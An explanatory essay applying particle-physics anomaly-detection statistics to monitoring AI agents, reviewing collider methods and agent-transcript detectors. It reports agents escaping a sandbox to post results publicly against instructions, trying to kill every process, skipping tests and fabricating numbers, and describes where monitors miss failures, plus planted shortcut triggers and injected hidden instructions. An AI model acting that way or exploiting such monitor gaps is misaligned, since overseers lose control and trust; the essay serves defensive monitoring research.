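# Lessons from particle physics anomaly detection for monitoring AI behavior

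## What does it mean to search for a failure that nobody has described?

Anomaly detection means searching for data that depart from an expected pattern, without specifying in advance how they will differ. Banks use it to spot card fraud. Particle physicists use it to look for particles that no theory has predicted, and they have strict rules for deciding when a departure counts as a discovery. People who oversee AI agents, which are programs that carry out long computer tasks with little supervision, face a similar problem. An agent can fail in a way that no one has seen before, so no one has written a check for it.

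### Collisions and known physics

The Large Hadron Collider (LHC), a particle accelerator at CERN, near Geneva, sends bunches of protons through each other 40 million times a second. Some protons collide, and part of their energy turns into new particles, most of which decay almost at once. Detectors around the collision points record tracks, deposits of energy, and narrow sprays of particles called jets. The record of one collision is called an event, and it is the basic unit of collider data.

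Nearly all events come from processes that the Standard Model, the theory of the known particles and forces, already describes. These events are the background. The signal is what the search is looking for, here a new particle. *ML-based Model Agnostic Searches in Particle Physics* (Amram, 2026) puts the rate of new particles at fewer than one in a billion collisions. *Hunting anomalies with an AI trigger* (Ngadiuba and Pierini, 2021) reports that a typical experiment can store about 1,000 of the 40 million events each second. A real-time system called the trigger picks which events to keep, and the rest are permanently lost.

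Physicists usually make that choice with a signal model, a description precise enough to predict from it what data the signal would produce. As Ngadiuba and Pierini explain, the analysts state their hypothesis in advance (say, a Higgs boson within some range of masses), and this determines which events they select, how they separate signal from background and how they read the result. They design the whole procedure on simulations and neighboring "control" data, and look at the real data of interest only after an internal review. This protects them from seeing what they hope to see. The approach also worked very well for the Higgs boson, which the LHC experiments found in 2012 with less data than the optimists had expected to need.

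The drawback is that a collision that fits nobody's hypothesis may never be recorded. Since the Higgs discovery, by Amram's count, physicists have run roughly 1,000 LHC searches at about three person-years each, and have found no new fundamental particle. There may be nothing to find at these energies, or physicists may have been looking in the wrong places. Radioactivity (1896), the muon (1936) and the afterglow of the Big Bang (1964) were all found by people who were not looking for them. Physicists run model-agnostic searches, which use no specific signal model, in case the other searches have been looking in the wrong places.

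### Agents and lists of known failures

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it run code, edit files or browse the web over many steps in pursuit of a goal. A transcript is the full record of one session: the instructions, any visible reasoning, the tool calls and their outputs. A monitor is any system that reads transcripts, or the model's internal activity, and flags some sessions for attention. Here, the background is normal behavior, which includes many honest mistakes and dead ends, and the signal is a failure that nobody has described.

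The usual checks on an agent, like a conventional collider search, start from a list of things to look for. A developer thinks of a way the model could do harm and builds an evaluation, or "eval", for it, which is a set of inputs and a rule for scoring whether the model did the right thing on each. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) explains that when the company calls a model "safer than its predecessor", it means that the model scored better on a set of evals that someone built. A model could improve on all of them and still have a fault that nobody thought to test for.

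OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 3, 2026) sorts the company's methods for checking whether models behave as intended. Static evals measure known risks, but their results may not carry over to real use (external validity), and a model may recognize that it is being tested (eval-awareness). Monitoring during training and internal deployment, along with simulated deployment, shows behavior that no test author scripted. Adversarial auditing deliberately stresses the model to find failures. Monitoring and auditing depend less on a prior description of the failure than static evals do, but they still depend on one to some degree, because a monitor flags what its instructions or training lead it to flag, and auditors try to provoke the kinds of failures they think of.

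OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model built to work alone for very long periods. Staff saw unwanted behavior that the existing evals had not captured, and paused access. In one case the model had instructions to post its results only to the company's Slack. It followed a benchmark's published instructions instead, got out of its closed environment, and posted the results on a public website. OpenAI turned such incidents into new evals, added a monitor that follows the whole session, and concluded that "no fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior."

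Each of those new evals adds to the list. The new monitor also works from a description, though a broad one. It looks for signs that the model is bypassing a user's constraint or a safety boundary. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations with the new safeguards on, the safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and reviewers judged all the misses to be low severity. That is good evidence about the kinds of failure the company had already seen, but much weaker evidence about unfamiliar ones.

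It is hard to tell how many unfamiliar failures there are. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* came out in September 2026 with six reports of "unexpected or concerning" behavior from the previous six months. Behavior could be concerning without being unexpected, so it is unclear how many of the six surprised anyone. Such reports can also cover only what somebody noticed.

### Signal and background in one formula

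A single formula covers both problems. Amram, Letizia and Kuusela (2026), in *Model-Agnostic Signal Discovery with Machine Learning*, a review of the collider methods, write the data as a mixture:

p_data(z) = (1 − λ) p_b(z) + λ p_s(z)

- z stands for the measurements on one item. For an event these might be energies and angles; for a transcript, the number of tool calls, or whether the agent skipped a software test.
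- p_b(z) is the probability of seeing those measurements if the item is background.
- p_s(z) is their probability if the item is signal.
- p_data(z) is their probability in the data as actually collected.
- λ (lambda) is the fraction of items that are signal, somewhere between 0 and 1.

A search tests whether λ is zero. In a conventional search, physicists have a good idea of p_b, take p_s from theory, and need to estimate only λ. In a model-agnostic search, p_s is also unknown.

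Suppose a company's coding agent runs 10,000 sessions a week, and in 2% of them it skips a software test it should have run, for ordinary reasons such as a slow or broken test. Then p_b(skip) = 0.02. An update introduces a new failure, and the agent skips a test in every affected session, so p_s(skip) = 1. If the failure affects 0.7% of sessions, then λ = 0.007, and the share of sessions with a skipped test rises from 2% to about 2.7%.

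The formula assumes that the signal consists of separate items added to the background. Amram and colleagues mention an exception in physics, where new and known processes can interfere and leave fewer events than expected in some places. The assumption is less reliable for agents, because an update that made every session slightly more careless would leave no distinct group of bad sessions for λ to measure.

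### How surprising is an excess?

To test whether λ is zero, an analyst chooses a test statistic, a number that grows as the data depart from the background. In the invented case, it can be the weekly count of sessions with a skipped test. Normal behavior gives 200 on average. If sessions are independent, chance moves the count up or down by about 14 in a typical week (the standard deviation, √(10,000 × 0.02 × 0.98)). After the update, the count is 270.

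The p-value is the probability, if there is only background, of getting a test statistic at least as large as the one observed. People often misread it as the probability that there is only background, which also depends on how plausible the signal was to begin with.

Because p-values in particle physics are tiny, physicists convert them to standard deviations, or sigmas, using the formula Z = Φ⁻¹(1 − p), where Φ is the cumulative distribution of the standard bell curve. Z is the point on the bell curve, measured in sigmas from the average, where the area left in the upper tail equals p. Three sigma corresponds to a p-value of about 0.00135, or 1 in 740, and five sigma, the customary threshold for claiming a discovery, to about 2.9 × 10⁻⁷, or 1 in 3.5 million. If the count follows a bell curve, the 270 sessions are (270 − 200)/14 = 5 sigma above the average. An exact calculation gives a little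 less.

The one in 3.5 million figure holds for a single count chosen in advance. Someone who watches hundreds of counts will see large excesses by chance more often, which physicists call the look-elsewhere effect. The figure also assumes that the normal rate is still 2%. If the rate had drifted to 2.5% because users brought different projects that week, a count of 270 would be unremarkable, and the chance of such a drift is far higher than one in 3.5 million.

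The false positive rate, α, is the probability of an alarm when only background is present. The analyst chooses α before looking at the data and calls a result significant if its p-value is below α. In a collider search, α usually applies to the entire dataset, and 1% would be too high to announce a new particle. A monitor that judges each transcript separately usually has a rate per transcript, so at 1% it would raise about 100 false alarms in every 10,000 normal sessions. A team that runs 10,000 sessions a week can accept that rate if someone has time to read the extra 100 transcripts.

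### Why the best test is out of reach

The likelihood ratio compares how well signal and background account for the same item:

L(z) = p_s(z) / p_b(z)

In the invented case, a session with a skipped test has L = 1/0.02 = 50, so the skip is fifty times as probable under the failure as under normal behavior. A session with no skip has L = 0.

The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a basic theorem of statistics, applies when both hypotheses (background only, and background plus signal) are fully specified. It states that, of all tests with the same false positive rate, the one based on the likelihood ratio detects the signal most often. Physicists rarely calculate this ratio directly. Instead, they train a classifier, a program that learns to tell two sets of labeled examples apart. As Amram and colleagues explain, such a classifier in effect learns the likelihood ratio, up to a rescaling that keeps examples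 in the same order.

An analyst can rank items from most to least signal-like without knowing λ, the fraction of items that are signal. For a single item, the ratio of "background plus signal" to "background only" is (1 − λ) + λL(z), which rises whenever L(z) rises. But the analyst does need p_s, the numerator of L(z), which a signal model provides. A physicist with a theory can simulate signal events and train on them, and a safety team with past incidents can train on those transcripts. When nobody has described the failure, there is nothing to simulate or label.

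Even if physicists know everything about a hypothetical particle except its mass, no single test is the best one at every mass. Searching with no knowledge of the signal is harder still, because no test can have power against every possible alternative, a result that Amram credits to Janssen (2000). Informally, a test with a low false positive rate can flag only a small part of what the background might produce, so it will miss a signal whose data fall outside that part.

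So "model-agnostic" is a matter of degree. Every method involves a choice about which departures count, and Amram and colleagues advise making that choice on physical grounds and running several methods that miss different things. For transcripts, much of the choice is deciding what z records. If z records only tool calls, no statistical method will detect an agent that does its work properly but misreports it to the user.

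The collider methods work without knowing p_s. Outlier detection drops the numerator of p_s(z)/p_b(z) and gives each item an anomaly score of roughly 1/p_b(z), so items that are rare in the background score high. Weak supervision trains a classifier on two mixed samples that contain different fractions of signal, without labels on individual items. A two-sample test checks whether two whole datasets come from the same distribution.

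### One strange item or many ordinary ones

An outlier is a single item that is improbable under the background distribution. A collective anomaly is a group of items that are each unremarkable alone but together occur more often than the background predicts.

Collider searches mostly look for the collective kind. Suppose a new particle decays into two photons. Physicists can calculate the mass of whatever produced the photons from their energies and directions, and they plot that mass for every event with two photons. The background forms a smooth curve, and the new particle adds a bump at its own mass. Inspecting any one event in the bump can't show whether it came from the new particle or from background, so the evidence is the number of events there. A single odd event is weak evidence, because ordinary physics will produce some very odd events in a large enough sample. Amram shows a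 collision with two peculiar jets, one of the most anomalous that CMS, a large experiment at the LHC, has picked out, and labels it not statistically significant.

Agents produce both kinds. In one session that OpenAI reported, commands kept hanging, and the model tried to kill every process it had permission to kill on that machine, but the instruction timed out before it took effect. A reviewer can see from that transcript alone that something is wrong. By contrast, in the invented case of a rise in skipped tests, about 70 of the 270 sessions come from the new failure and 200 are the usual ones. If the two sorts look alike, a reviewer who opens a session at random has about a one in four chance of picking a case of the new failure, and can't tell whether they have.

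A monitor that reads transcripts one at a time can therefore miss the skipped tests completely, however carefully it reads. OpenAI's whole-session monitor addresses a related problem on a smaller scale, in which each step looks acceptable but the sequence leads to an outcome no one would approve. But it works within one session, and a rise from 2% to 2.7% is visible only across sessions. Outliers still deserve more attention here than physicists give them because, unlike an odd collision, a single agent session can do harm, such as deleting a database.

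### How the terms correspond

The vocabulary of the two fields lines up as follows, in several places only loosely.

| Collider | AI agents | How close is the match? |
|---|---|---|
| Event | Transcript | Loose. Collisions are independent and yield the same kinds of measurement each time. Transcripts vary enormously in length and content, and one session can affect the next. |
| Known physics | Normal behavior | Loose. The Standard Model lets physicists simulate background. Normal behavior has no such theory, and it shifts with users, tasks and model updates. |
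| New particle | Undescribed failure | Loose. A particle has fixed properties. A failure may take a different form in each task, and a model may act differently when it suspects a test. |
| Signal fraction λ | Share of sessions with the failure | Close, if the failure is confined to some sessions. |
| Trigger | First-stage monitor | Fairly close. Both select a few items for scarce attention, but a trigger's rejects are gone, while a company can store transcripts and read them again. |

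## Does being unusual mean that something is wrong?

The simplest search without a signal model is outlier detection, which scores each item by how rare it is in the background. Nearly all collider data are background, so physicists can train an outlier detector on real events, without simulations or labels. CMS runs two such detectors, AXOL1TL and CICADA, in its trigger. Showing that a high-scoring item is a new particle or, in AI monitoring, a failure takes further work.

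### How a program learns what is normal

The most common tool is the autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input and then tries to restore it. Finke, Krämer and colleagues (2021), in *Autoencoders for unsupervised anomaly detection in high energy physics*, built one for jets. It works like this:

1. Each jet becomes a picture of 40 × 40 pixels, in which brightness stands for energy. That makes 1,600 numbers, z.
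2. An encoder, E, squeezes the picture into 32 numbers.
3. A decoder, D, tries to rebuild the picture from those 32.
4. The reconstruction error, ‖z − D(E(z))‖², adds up the squared differences between the original pixels and the rebuilt ones.
5. Training on 100,000 background jets adjusts E and D to make this error small.

The network can't compress 1,600 arbitrary numbers into 32 and then recover them, so it has to rely on regularities in the jets it trains on. It should reconstruct a new jet accurately if the jet has the same regularities, and poorly if it has different ones. The reconstruction error therefore serves as the anomaly score.

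It is only a rough stand-in for 1/p_b(z). Other networks estimate p_b more directly. A variational autoencoder has an extra term in its training that pushes the compressed codes toward a bell curve, so an analyst can look up how probable a new event's code is. A normalizing flow learns a reversible transformation, y = f(z), that turns the complicated data into a simple distribution with a known density. The density of the original data is then

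p_z(z) = p_y(f(z)) · |det(df/dz)|

The last factor, the Jacobian determinant, corrects for how much f stretches or squeezes the space around z. Amram and colleagues report that physicists generally expect flows to model complicated data more accurately than variational autoencoders do.

All of these methods assume that the signal lies where background is sparse. Kasieczka, Mastandrea and colleagues (2022) point out in *Anomaly Detection under Coordinate Transformations* that the methods may miss even a large signal if it lies among ordinary events. Whether background is sparse at a given point in the data depends on how the analyst describes the data.

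### Rare in which variables?

A density is an amount per unit of something, so it changes when the units stretch unevenly. Amram and colleagues give a short example. Take a measurement z that is never negative, and suppose that its square, y = z², has the density

p_y(y) = k e^(−ky)

where k is a positive constant. This is highest at y = 0, so a detector that works with y treats an event at zero as the most ordinary one possible. The change-of-variables formula gives the density of z itself:

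p_z(z) = p_y(z²) · 2z = 2kz e^(−kz²)

This density is zero at z = 0 and peaks at z = 1/√(2k), so a detector that uses z ranks the same event, at z = 0, as the strangest possible.

With k = 1, about 1% of events have y below 0.01. These events are crowded into an interval 0.01 wide on the y scale, but they look sparse on the z scale because the same events are spread between 0 and 0.1, an interval ten times as wide.

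Changing units, such as from grams to kilograms, doesn't change how events rank by unusualness, because it multiplies every value by the same number. But an analyst can also replace each value with the share of background events below it, which spreads the background evenly and leaves it with no outliers.

Kasieczka and colleagues tried this on invented data with two variables. The signal had the same bell curve as the background, but shifted up by one standard deviation in each variable. An autoencoder and a normalizing flow both did reasonably well on the original data, but failed to find the signal after the even-spreading transformation. After another transformation, which crowded the background into the range where the signal lay, both systematically ranked signal as more normal than background. A classifier trained by weak supervision did equally well in all three cases, because it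 learns the ratio p_s/p_b, in which the Jacobian cancels. On realistic simulated collisions the effect was smaller, but still large enough to matter.

*Perfect density models cannot guarantee anomaly detection* (2020) states a general principle that, with unlimited data and a perfect network, reversibly changing how items are described should not change which ones count as anomalous, because it neither adds nor removes information. Scores based on density violate this principle no matter how well the model is trained.

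Physicists can reply that they don't pick their variables at random, since energies and angles are natural choices supported by a century of theory. The natural variables of a transcript are much harder to identify. Suppose that an agent's typical session lasts 100 steps, and that the logarithm of session length follows a bell curve, with about two thirds of sessions between 37 and 272 steps. If we measure length in steps, the density at 1,000 steps is about 30 times lower than at 5, so a 1,000-step session is more unusual than a 5-step one. If we use the logarithm instead, the density at 5 steps is about six times lower than at 1,000, so the shorter session is more unusual. A reviewer with time to read only one of them will see either an agent that ran for a very long time or one that gave up almost at once, depending on a choice of variable that somebody may have made for convenience.

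The problem is worse for text. To score the wording of a transcript, a program first converts the text into an embedding, a list of numbers designed so that similar texts get similar lists. One embedding method might separate transcripts mostly by topic, and another mostly by tone or format. A rude message in a routine database session could be unremarkable under the first method and an extreme outlier under the second.

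### Why simple things look normal

Autoencoders have another weakness, called complexity bias. Like earlier work, Finke and colleagues found that an autoencoder trained on ordinary jets, which come from light quarks and gluons, flagged unfamiliar jets from top quarks. But when they trained the same network on top-quark jets and used it to flag ordinary ones, it did worse than picking at random. If it was really detecting unfamiliarity, it should have worked in both directions.

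A top quark decays into three sprays of particles that merge into one jet, so its picture has more lit pixels and more structure. The autoencoder learned mainly to restore the brightest pixels. After about 100 passes through the training data, it restored the four brightest very well but failed to restore most of the dimmer ones. A simple picture has little else in it, so the error stays low even if the training data included no such pictures. The original success was therefore only partly due to top-quark jets being new, and also depended on their being complicated.

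Finke and colleagues got both directions to work with one set-up by changing how they prepared the images and measured the error. They also stressed that nobody had yet built a powerful autoencoder that worked for any signal. Amram and colleagues describe another remedy, which is to penalize the network during training for restoring unfamiliar data too well. Similar biases also appear in networks that estimate density directly.

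Choosing the detector's settings is a related problem. In *Challenges for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Particle Physics*, Fraser, Homiller and colleagues varied the settings of a variational autoencoder and found that the best ones for detecting top-quark jets were not the best for jets from another known particle, the W boson. The settings that described the background best were not the best for finding signals either. So an analyst can't choose the settings by looking at background alone, and an analyst who tunes the detector until it finds a known test signal is again assuming what a signal looks like.

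### Unusual activity inside a model

A monitor for an AI agent can examine the model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers as it works, which have no equivalent in collider data. Mechanistic anomaly detection looks for outliers in these activations. Researchers hope to notice when a model reaches an answer in an unusual way, even if the answer looks fine.

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) tested the idea on models with a planted fault. The researchers trained two small language models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, to answer correctly when a prompt contained one of 16 "Alice-like" names and to use a faulty shortcut when it contained one of 16 "Bob-like" names. They trained the detectors only on trusted examples, which were easy questions with Alice-like names, and tested them on hard questions with unfamiliar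 names of both kinds. One typical detector used the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a model's activations are from the average of the trusted examples, adjusted for how much each direction normally varies.

The results below are AUROCs averaged over many detectors. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen anomalous item scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1.

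| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Squaring | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| City populations | 0.91 | 0.49 |
| Sentiment of a text | 0.49 | 0.53 |

Detection was very good on arithmetic and close to guessing on sentiment, although both models had learned the sentiment quirk. On the population task, detection worked on one model but not the other, though the test was awkward because the share of "true" answers differed sharply between the easy and hard questions. No detector was good across all models and tasks. Most of the detectors based on activations drew the same distinctions, with correlations of 0.97 or more between their results, so there was little to gain from combining them. Adding a detector of a different kind, based on how much each part of the model influenced the answer, didn't help either.

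The original version of the task had only one Alice and one Bob, so a detector could do well just by noticing an unfamiliar name. When Johnston and colleagues added more names, performance fell or failed to improve on every task except one. The detectors also flagged cases where Bob's shortcut gave the right answer about as well as cases where it gave the wrong one (0.84 against 0.81 for one detector on Mistral). Mechanistic anomaly detection is supposed to do this, since it monitors the process and not the result, but it means that an alarm doesn't show that anything went wrong.

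### Unusual sessions

Most companies that use agents have no access to the model's activations, so they have to work from transcripts. Few researchers have studied anomaly detection in transcripts. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 90 studies of agent records and classed nine as anomaly detection. Some of these check for a specified pattern, such as an agent repeating the same steps, and do not learn what is normal.

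The best detection results come from agents with a fixed routine. *TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) records the order in which an agent calls its tools, works out which tools normally come before which, and has a language model summarize when each sequence is appropriate. It flags a new session that contains an unseen sequence, or a familiar one in the wrong circumstances, such as sending a patient with foot pain to an ear, nose and throat clinic. The researchers built two test agents, one for clinic triage and one for company purchasing, and generated 1,300 normal and 300 abnormal sessions for each. Using DeepSeek-V3, TraceAegis caught 96% of the abnormal triage sessions, and 97% of its alarms were correct. The same model without the profile of normal behavior caught 78%. In a technology company's internal security exercise, TraceAegis caught 132 of 140 planted disturbances of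 an agent's workflow.

A clinic triage agent does much the same thing every time, so a departure from its routine is informative. A coding agent has no such routine, so a sequence of tool calls that hasn't been seen before is only weak evidence that something is wrong.

*LumiMAS* (Solomon, Yerushalmi Levi et al., 2025) applied autoencoders to a wider range of systems, each made up of several cooperating agents. It trained one autoencoder on 35 measures of execution (such as duration, number of tools and amount of text), another on embeddings of the agents' text, and a third on a combination of the two. Each system had more than 2,000 normal runs and a test set of 200 runs, half of them failures, so guessing gives an accuracy of 50%.

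| Failure | Execution measures | Text | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web page with hidden instructions | 94% | 91% | 94% |
| Malicious instructions in the user's prompt | 71% | 82% | 80% |
| Made-up answers | 76% | 72% | 77% |
| Biased answers | 59% | 61% | 66% |
| False documents in the agent's database | 52% | 72% | 48% |

The hidden instructions sent the agent through an endless series of links, which changes almost everything about a run. False documents changed what the agent said but hardly changed how it worked, so the execution measures were nearly useless for detecting them, and combining those measures with the text made detection worse. This is a more severe form of the earlier problem of variables, because the execution measures leave out the relevant information altogether. The method also needs some labels, because Solomon and colleagues set the alarm threshold using a second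 set of runs that included known failures.

The researchers also changed one of the applications, a trip planner, without retraining the detector. When they reworded the description of one agent, the share of normal runs that raised an alarm rose from 25% to 27%. When they gave the agents a new tool for checking the weather, the share rose to 89%, even though the planner was working properly and could now do slightly more. Retraining takes only about an hour on an ordinary processor, but somebody must first collect new runs and check that they are normal.

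### Adding up small surprises

Some failures have no single strange step. Dubey (2026), in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, built a detector for these. It trains only on healthy runs, from which it learns to predict each step of a session from the steps before. The surprise at a step is the error of this prediction, and a running total, S, accumulates it:

S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + u_t − κ)

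u_t is the surprise at step t compared with healthy runs, and κ is an allowance subtracted at every step. If κ is 0.5 and each step has a surprise of 1, the total grows by 0.5 a step and reaches 5 after ten steps, even though no single step stood out. The effect of an isolated odd step on the total soon fades. The detector keeps separate totals for the text, the model's uncertainty about its words and the actions taken, and bases the alarm on the largest total.

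Dubey tested the detector on 2,823 sessions from several models and agent frameworks. Depending on the set of real runs, it caught between 48% and 100% of agents stuck in loops, but at most 20% of cases where an agent received the wrong document. It also did not transfer from one model to another. After training on healthy runs of Qwen 2.5 7B, it scored 0.53 on Llama 3.1 8B, about the same as guessing, and raised alarms on 75% of healthy runs. After retraining on Llama, it scored 0.89.

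Dubey deliberately injected the failures in most of these tests. A smaller test used 30 sessions with no injected failures. Eleven failed on their own: seven agents stopped silently without finishing, three made up numbers, and one mixed in unsupported material. The detector performed poorly. It caught one of the three fabrications, ranked the failures as a group no higher than healthy runs, and raised alarms on 36% of the healthy runs even after adjustment for the more random settings used. Eleven failures are too few for a precise estimate, but they are the most like those a monitor would need to detect in practice.

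The outlier detector missed the silent stops, perhaps for a reason similar to the one in the jet experiment, since a session that ends early is simple and contains little that could look unusual. A five-line program that checked whether the last step was empty or a bare tool call caught all seven. In a further comparison, simple checks that recomputed an agent's totals from the data it had received caught 60% of failures, with no false alarms in 63 healthy runs. The outlier detector caught 54%, with 11 false alarms. Dubey had written the checks after looking at some of those failures, but in 120 new runs they still caught 54% of failures, again with no false alarms. When someone can describe a failure, a specific check is usually the better tool. The main reason to use outlier detection is to catch failures that nobody has described, but those are also the hardest to test it on.

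### What a high score is worth

Tests like these make detectors look better than they would in use, because failures make up so much of the test data. *Current Time Series Anomaly Detection Benchmarks are Flawed* (2020) criticizes tests on other kinds of records for the same reason, noting that in most real settings the probability that an item is anomalous is only slightly above zero.

The results for TraceAegis on the triage agent, which are the most favorable of those above, imply false alarms on about 3.3% of normal sessions. Suppose the same rates held for a company with 10,000 sessions a week, of which 10 were failures. TraceAegis would catch nine or ten of the failures and raise about 330 false alarms. The share of alarms that were correct would fall from 97% to about 3%, even though the detector's error rates were the same.

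Most sessions that an outlier detector flags will be harmless but unfamiliar, such as those involving a new tool or a user with an odd project. The outlier score can't separate these from failures because it is calculated only from what normal sessions look like. Whether a session went wrong also depends on what the user asked for and what the agent had permission to do. Sending a thousand emails may be very unusual for an agent but still be exactly what the user wanted.

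By the same arithmetic, the score can still be useful. Someone who read sessions at random would find one failure in every 1,000, while someone who read only the flagged ones would find one in about 35. That makes the score a good way to order a review queue, provided that the failures rank near the top. A respectable AUROC doesn't guarantee this, because it averages over the whole ranking and reviewers read only the top. On AFTraj-2K, a collection of agent runs assembled by other researchers, Dubey's detector had an AUROC of 0.75, but at a threshold meant to allow 5% false alarms it caught only 4.8% of the failures.

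Companies have begun to use outlier scores in this limited role. Google's Agent Anomaly Detection scans all sessions with a statistical test that takes little compute, then passes the unusual ones to a language model for a closer reading. *Google's new agent security system detects tool misuse, loops and rogue behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes it as available in private preview.

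## How can a classifier learn to find something that nobody has labelled?

An outlier detector uses only p_b, the denominator of the likelihood ratio p_s/p_b. Weak supervision trains an ordinary classifier to tell which of two mixed samples an item came from, and this recovers the ranking that the full ratio would give.

### Two mixtures in place of two labels

Metodiev, Nachman and Thaler (2017), in *Classification without labels*, proved that this works and called the method CWoLa, pronounced "koala". Call the samples M1 and M2, and let f1 and f2 be the fractions of signal in them. The mixture formula then applies to each:

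p_M1(z) = f1 p_s(z) + (1 − f1) p_b(z)

p_M2(z) = f2 p_s(z) + (1 − f2) p_b(z)

By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the best classifier for telling M1 from M2 ranks items by the ratio of these two probabilities. Dividing both by p_b(z) gives

p_M1(z) / p_M2(z) = (f1 L + 1 − f1) / (f2 L + 1 − f2)

where L = p_s(z)/p_b(z) is the ratio an analyst would use if the signal were known. The slope of this expression, as L increases, is

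(f1 − f2) / (f2 L + 1 − f2)²

The denominator is a square, so the slope is positive whenever f1 is larger than f2. An item with a higher L then always has a higher M1-to-M2 ratio, so the two rankings are identical. If f1 is smaller than f2, the order is reversed. If they are equal, the ratio is 1 for every item and the classifier has nothing to learn.

Suppose f1 is 1% and f2 is 0.1%. An item with L = 1, which is equally probable under signal and background, has a ratio of (0.01 + 0.99)/(0.001 + 0.999) = 1. An item with L = 50, like the session with a skipped test in the earlier example, has a ratio of (0.5 + 0.99)/(0.05 + 0.999), or about 1.42. A classifier trained on equal numbers of items from M1 and M2 would give the first item a 50% chance of coming from M1 and the second about 59%. A classifier trained on equal numbers of labeled signal and background items would give the second a 98%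 chance of being signal. Weak supervision moves the scores closer together but keeps them in the same order, which is enough for a search that keeps only the top-scoring items.

The analyst can train the classifier without knowing f1 or f2, but needs more information to work out what share of signal and background a given cutoff keeps. Metodiev and colleagues suggest using a small extra sample with known fractions for this. Physicists searching for new particles have no such sample, so they count the events that survive the cutoff and compare the count with a separate estimate of the background.

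Metodiev and colleagues trained a network to distinguish quark jets from gluon jets in simulated data, using five measurements of each jet. One sample was 80% quark jets and the other 20%. After training on 150,000 jets, the network did about as well as one trained with correct labels. The test was easy because the fractions were far apart and because the researchers made both samples by mixing the same pure jets, so the background was identical in each. They also cautioned that CWoLa does not apply if one of the two classes is missing from the data, as an exotic new particle may be. Physicists who use it to search for new particles have to assume that a few are already in the data and guess where they are concentrated.

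### The bump hunt

Physicists can use mass to guess which events might contain a new particle, since the particle would add a bump to the smooth background curve. In a bump hunt, analysts choose a narrow window of mass, called the signal region, and fit a curve to the data in the ranges on either side, called the sidebands. They use the curve to predict how many background events will fall inside the window, compare this with the actual count, then move the window and repeat. They only need to assume that the particle has a fairly definite mass, and they often don't need to simulate the background.

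The weakness of a bump hunt is that a large background can hide a small bump. Suppose a window contains 40,000 background events and 400 signal events. Chance moves the background count by about √40,000 = 200, so the excess is only 2 sigma. Now suppose that a classifier discards 99% of the background and keeps a quarter of the signal. That leaves 100 signal events on top of 400 background events, where chance accounts for about 20, and the excess is 5 sigma. In general, a cut multiplies the significance by roughly

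ε_s / √ε_b

where ε_s and ε_b are the fractions of signal and background that it keeps. Here that is 0.25/√0.01 = 2.5.

Collins, Howe and Nachman (2018), in *Anomaly Detection for Resonant New Physics with Machine Learning*, pointed out that a bump hunt already supplies the two samples that CWoLa needs. If a new particle has a mass inside the window, the signal region contains a larger fraction of signal than the sidebands do. Their method, now called CWoLa Hunting, goes as follows:

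1. Choose features of the events, such as the internal structure of the jets, that do not depend on the mass.
2. Mark out a signal region around one mass, with sidebands close to it.
3. Split the events at random into several equal parts, called folds.
4. Set one fold aside and train a classifier on the others to tell signal-region events from sideband events, using only the chosen features. Apply it to the fold that was set aside, and keep a small fraction of events with the highest scores. Repeat this for each fold.
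5. Combine the surviving events and plot their masses. Fit a smooth curve outside the window and test for an excess inside it.
6. Move the window to another mass and start again.

Collins and colleagues tried this on simulated collisions that included an invented particle with a mass of 3 TeV, about 3,200 times that of a proton. It decays into a W boson and a second unknown particle, which decays into two more W bosons, producing two jets with unusual internal structure. The window contained about 500 signal events and 79,000 background events, an excess of 1.8 sigma with no visible bump. The classifier received six measurements of each jet. When the researchers kept only the 0.2% of events with the highest scores, a clear bump appeared, with a local significance of 7 sigma. They found no significant bump when they repeated the procedure without the signal.

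The events the classifier selected also showed some of the particle's properties. In many of them, the heavier jet contained few tracks and had a mass near 400 GeV (0.4 TeV), the mass of the second unknown particle. A physicist who found such a bump in real data could use these properties to design a conventional search. Existing searches for pairs of known bosons, which use classifiers trained on labeled simulations, could not reveal this signal.

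### Synthetic background

The sidebands are an imperfect substitute for the background inside the window, because the properties of background events change with mass. *Classifying Anomalies Through Outer Density Estimation (CATHODE)* (Hallin, Isaacson and colleagues, 2021) introduced a method that replaces the sideband events with synthetic ones. Analysts train a normalizing flow on the sidebands to learn how the features of background events vary with mass. Since a flow is reversible, they can then run it backwards, feeding it random numbers and a mass from inside the window to produce an event with the features that background should have at that mass. Finally, they train a classifier to tell the real events in the window from the synthetic ones.

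This works if the background changes smoothly enough with mass for the flow to fill in the gap between the sidebands. The method also gives the classifier more training examples. In their main test, Hallin and colleagues used 200,000 synthetic events, whereas CWoLa Hunting had only about 65,000 real sideband events.

The test data contained 772 signal events and about 121,000 background events in the window, an initial excess of 2.2 sigma. At their best cutoffs, CATHODE multiplied the significance by 14 and CWoLa Hunting by 11. A third method, ANODE, which estimates the two densities separately and divides one by the other, multiplied it by 6.5. CATHODE did about as well as an "idealized" detector trained to compare the data with a perfect sample of background. That is close to the best possible result for any method that compares data with background, but the test used one simulated signal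 in a window already centered on the right mass.

Other methods build the background sample differently. SALAD uses simulated collisions to help fill the gap between the sidebands, and CURTAINS shifts real sideband events to the masses inside the window. Amram and colleagues report that these methods and CATHODE seem to perform about equally well.

### False bumps

The proof behind CWoLa assumes that background events are alike in both samples. If 99% of the events in the window are background, even a slight difference between that background and the comparison sample can outweigh the signal, and the classifier will then learn that difference instead.

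Jet momentum is a risky input because heavier pairs of jets tend to have more of it. A classifier that receives the momentum can use it to recognize events from the window. It then gives high scores to background events there, and the cutoff keeps too many of them. Suppose the window holds 80,000 background events and no signal, and the cutoff keeps 1% of background in the sidebands but 1.1% in the window. The curve predicts 800 events but the count is 880, a false excess of almost 3 sigma.

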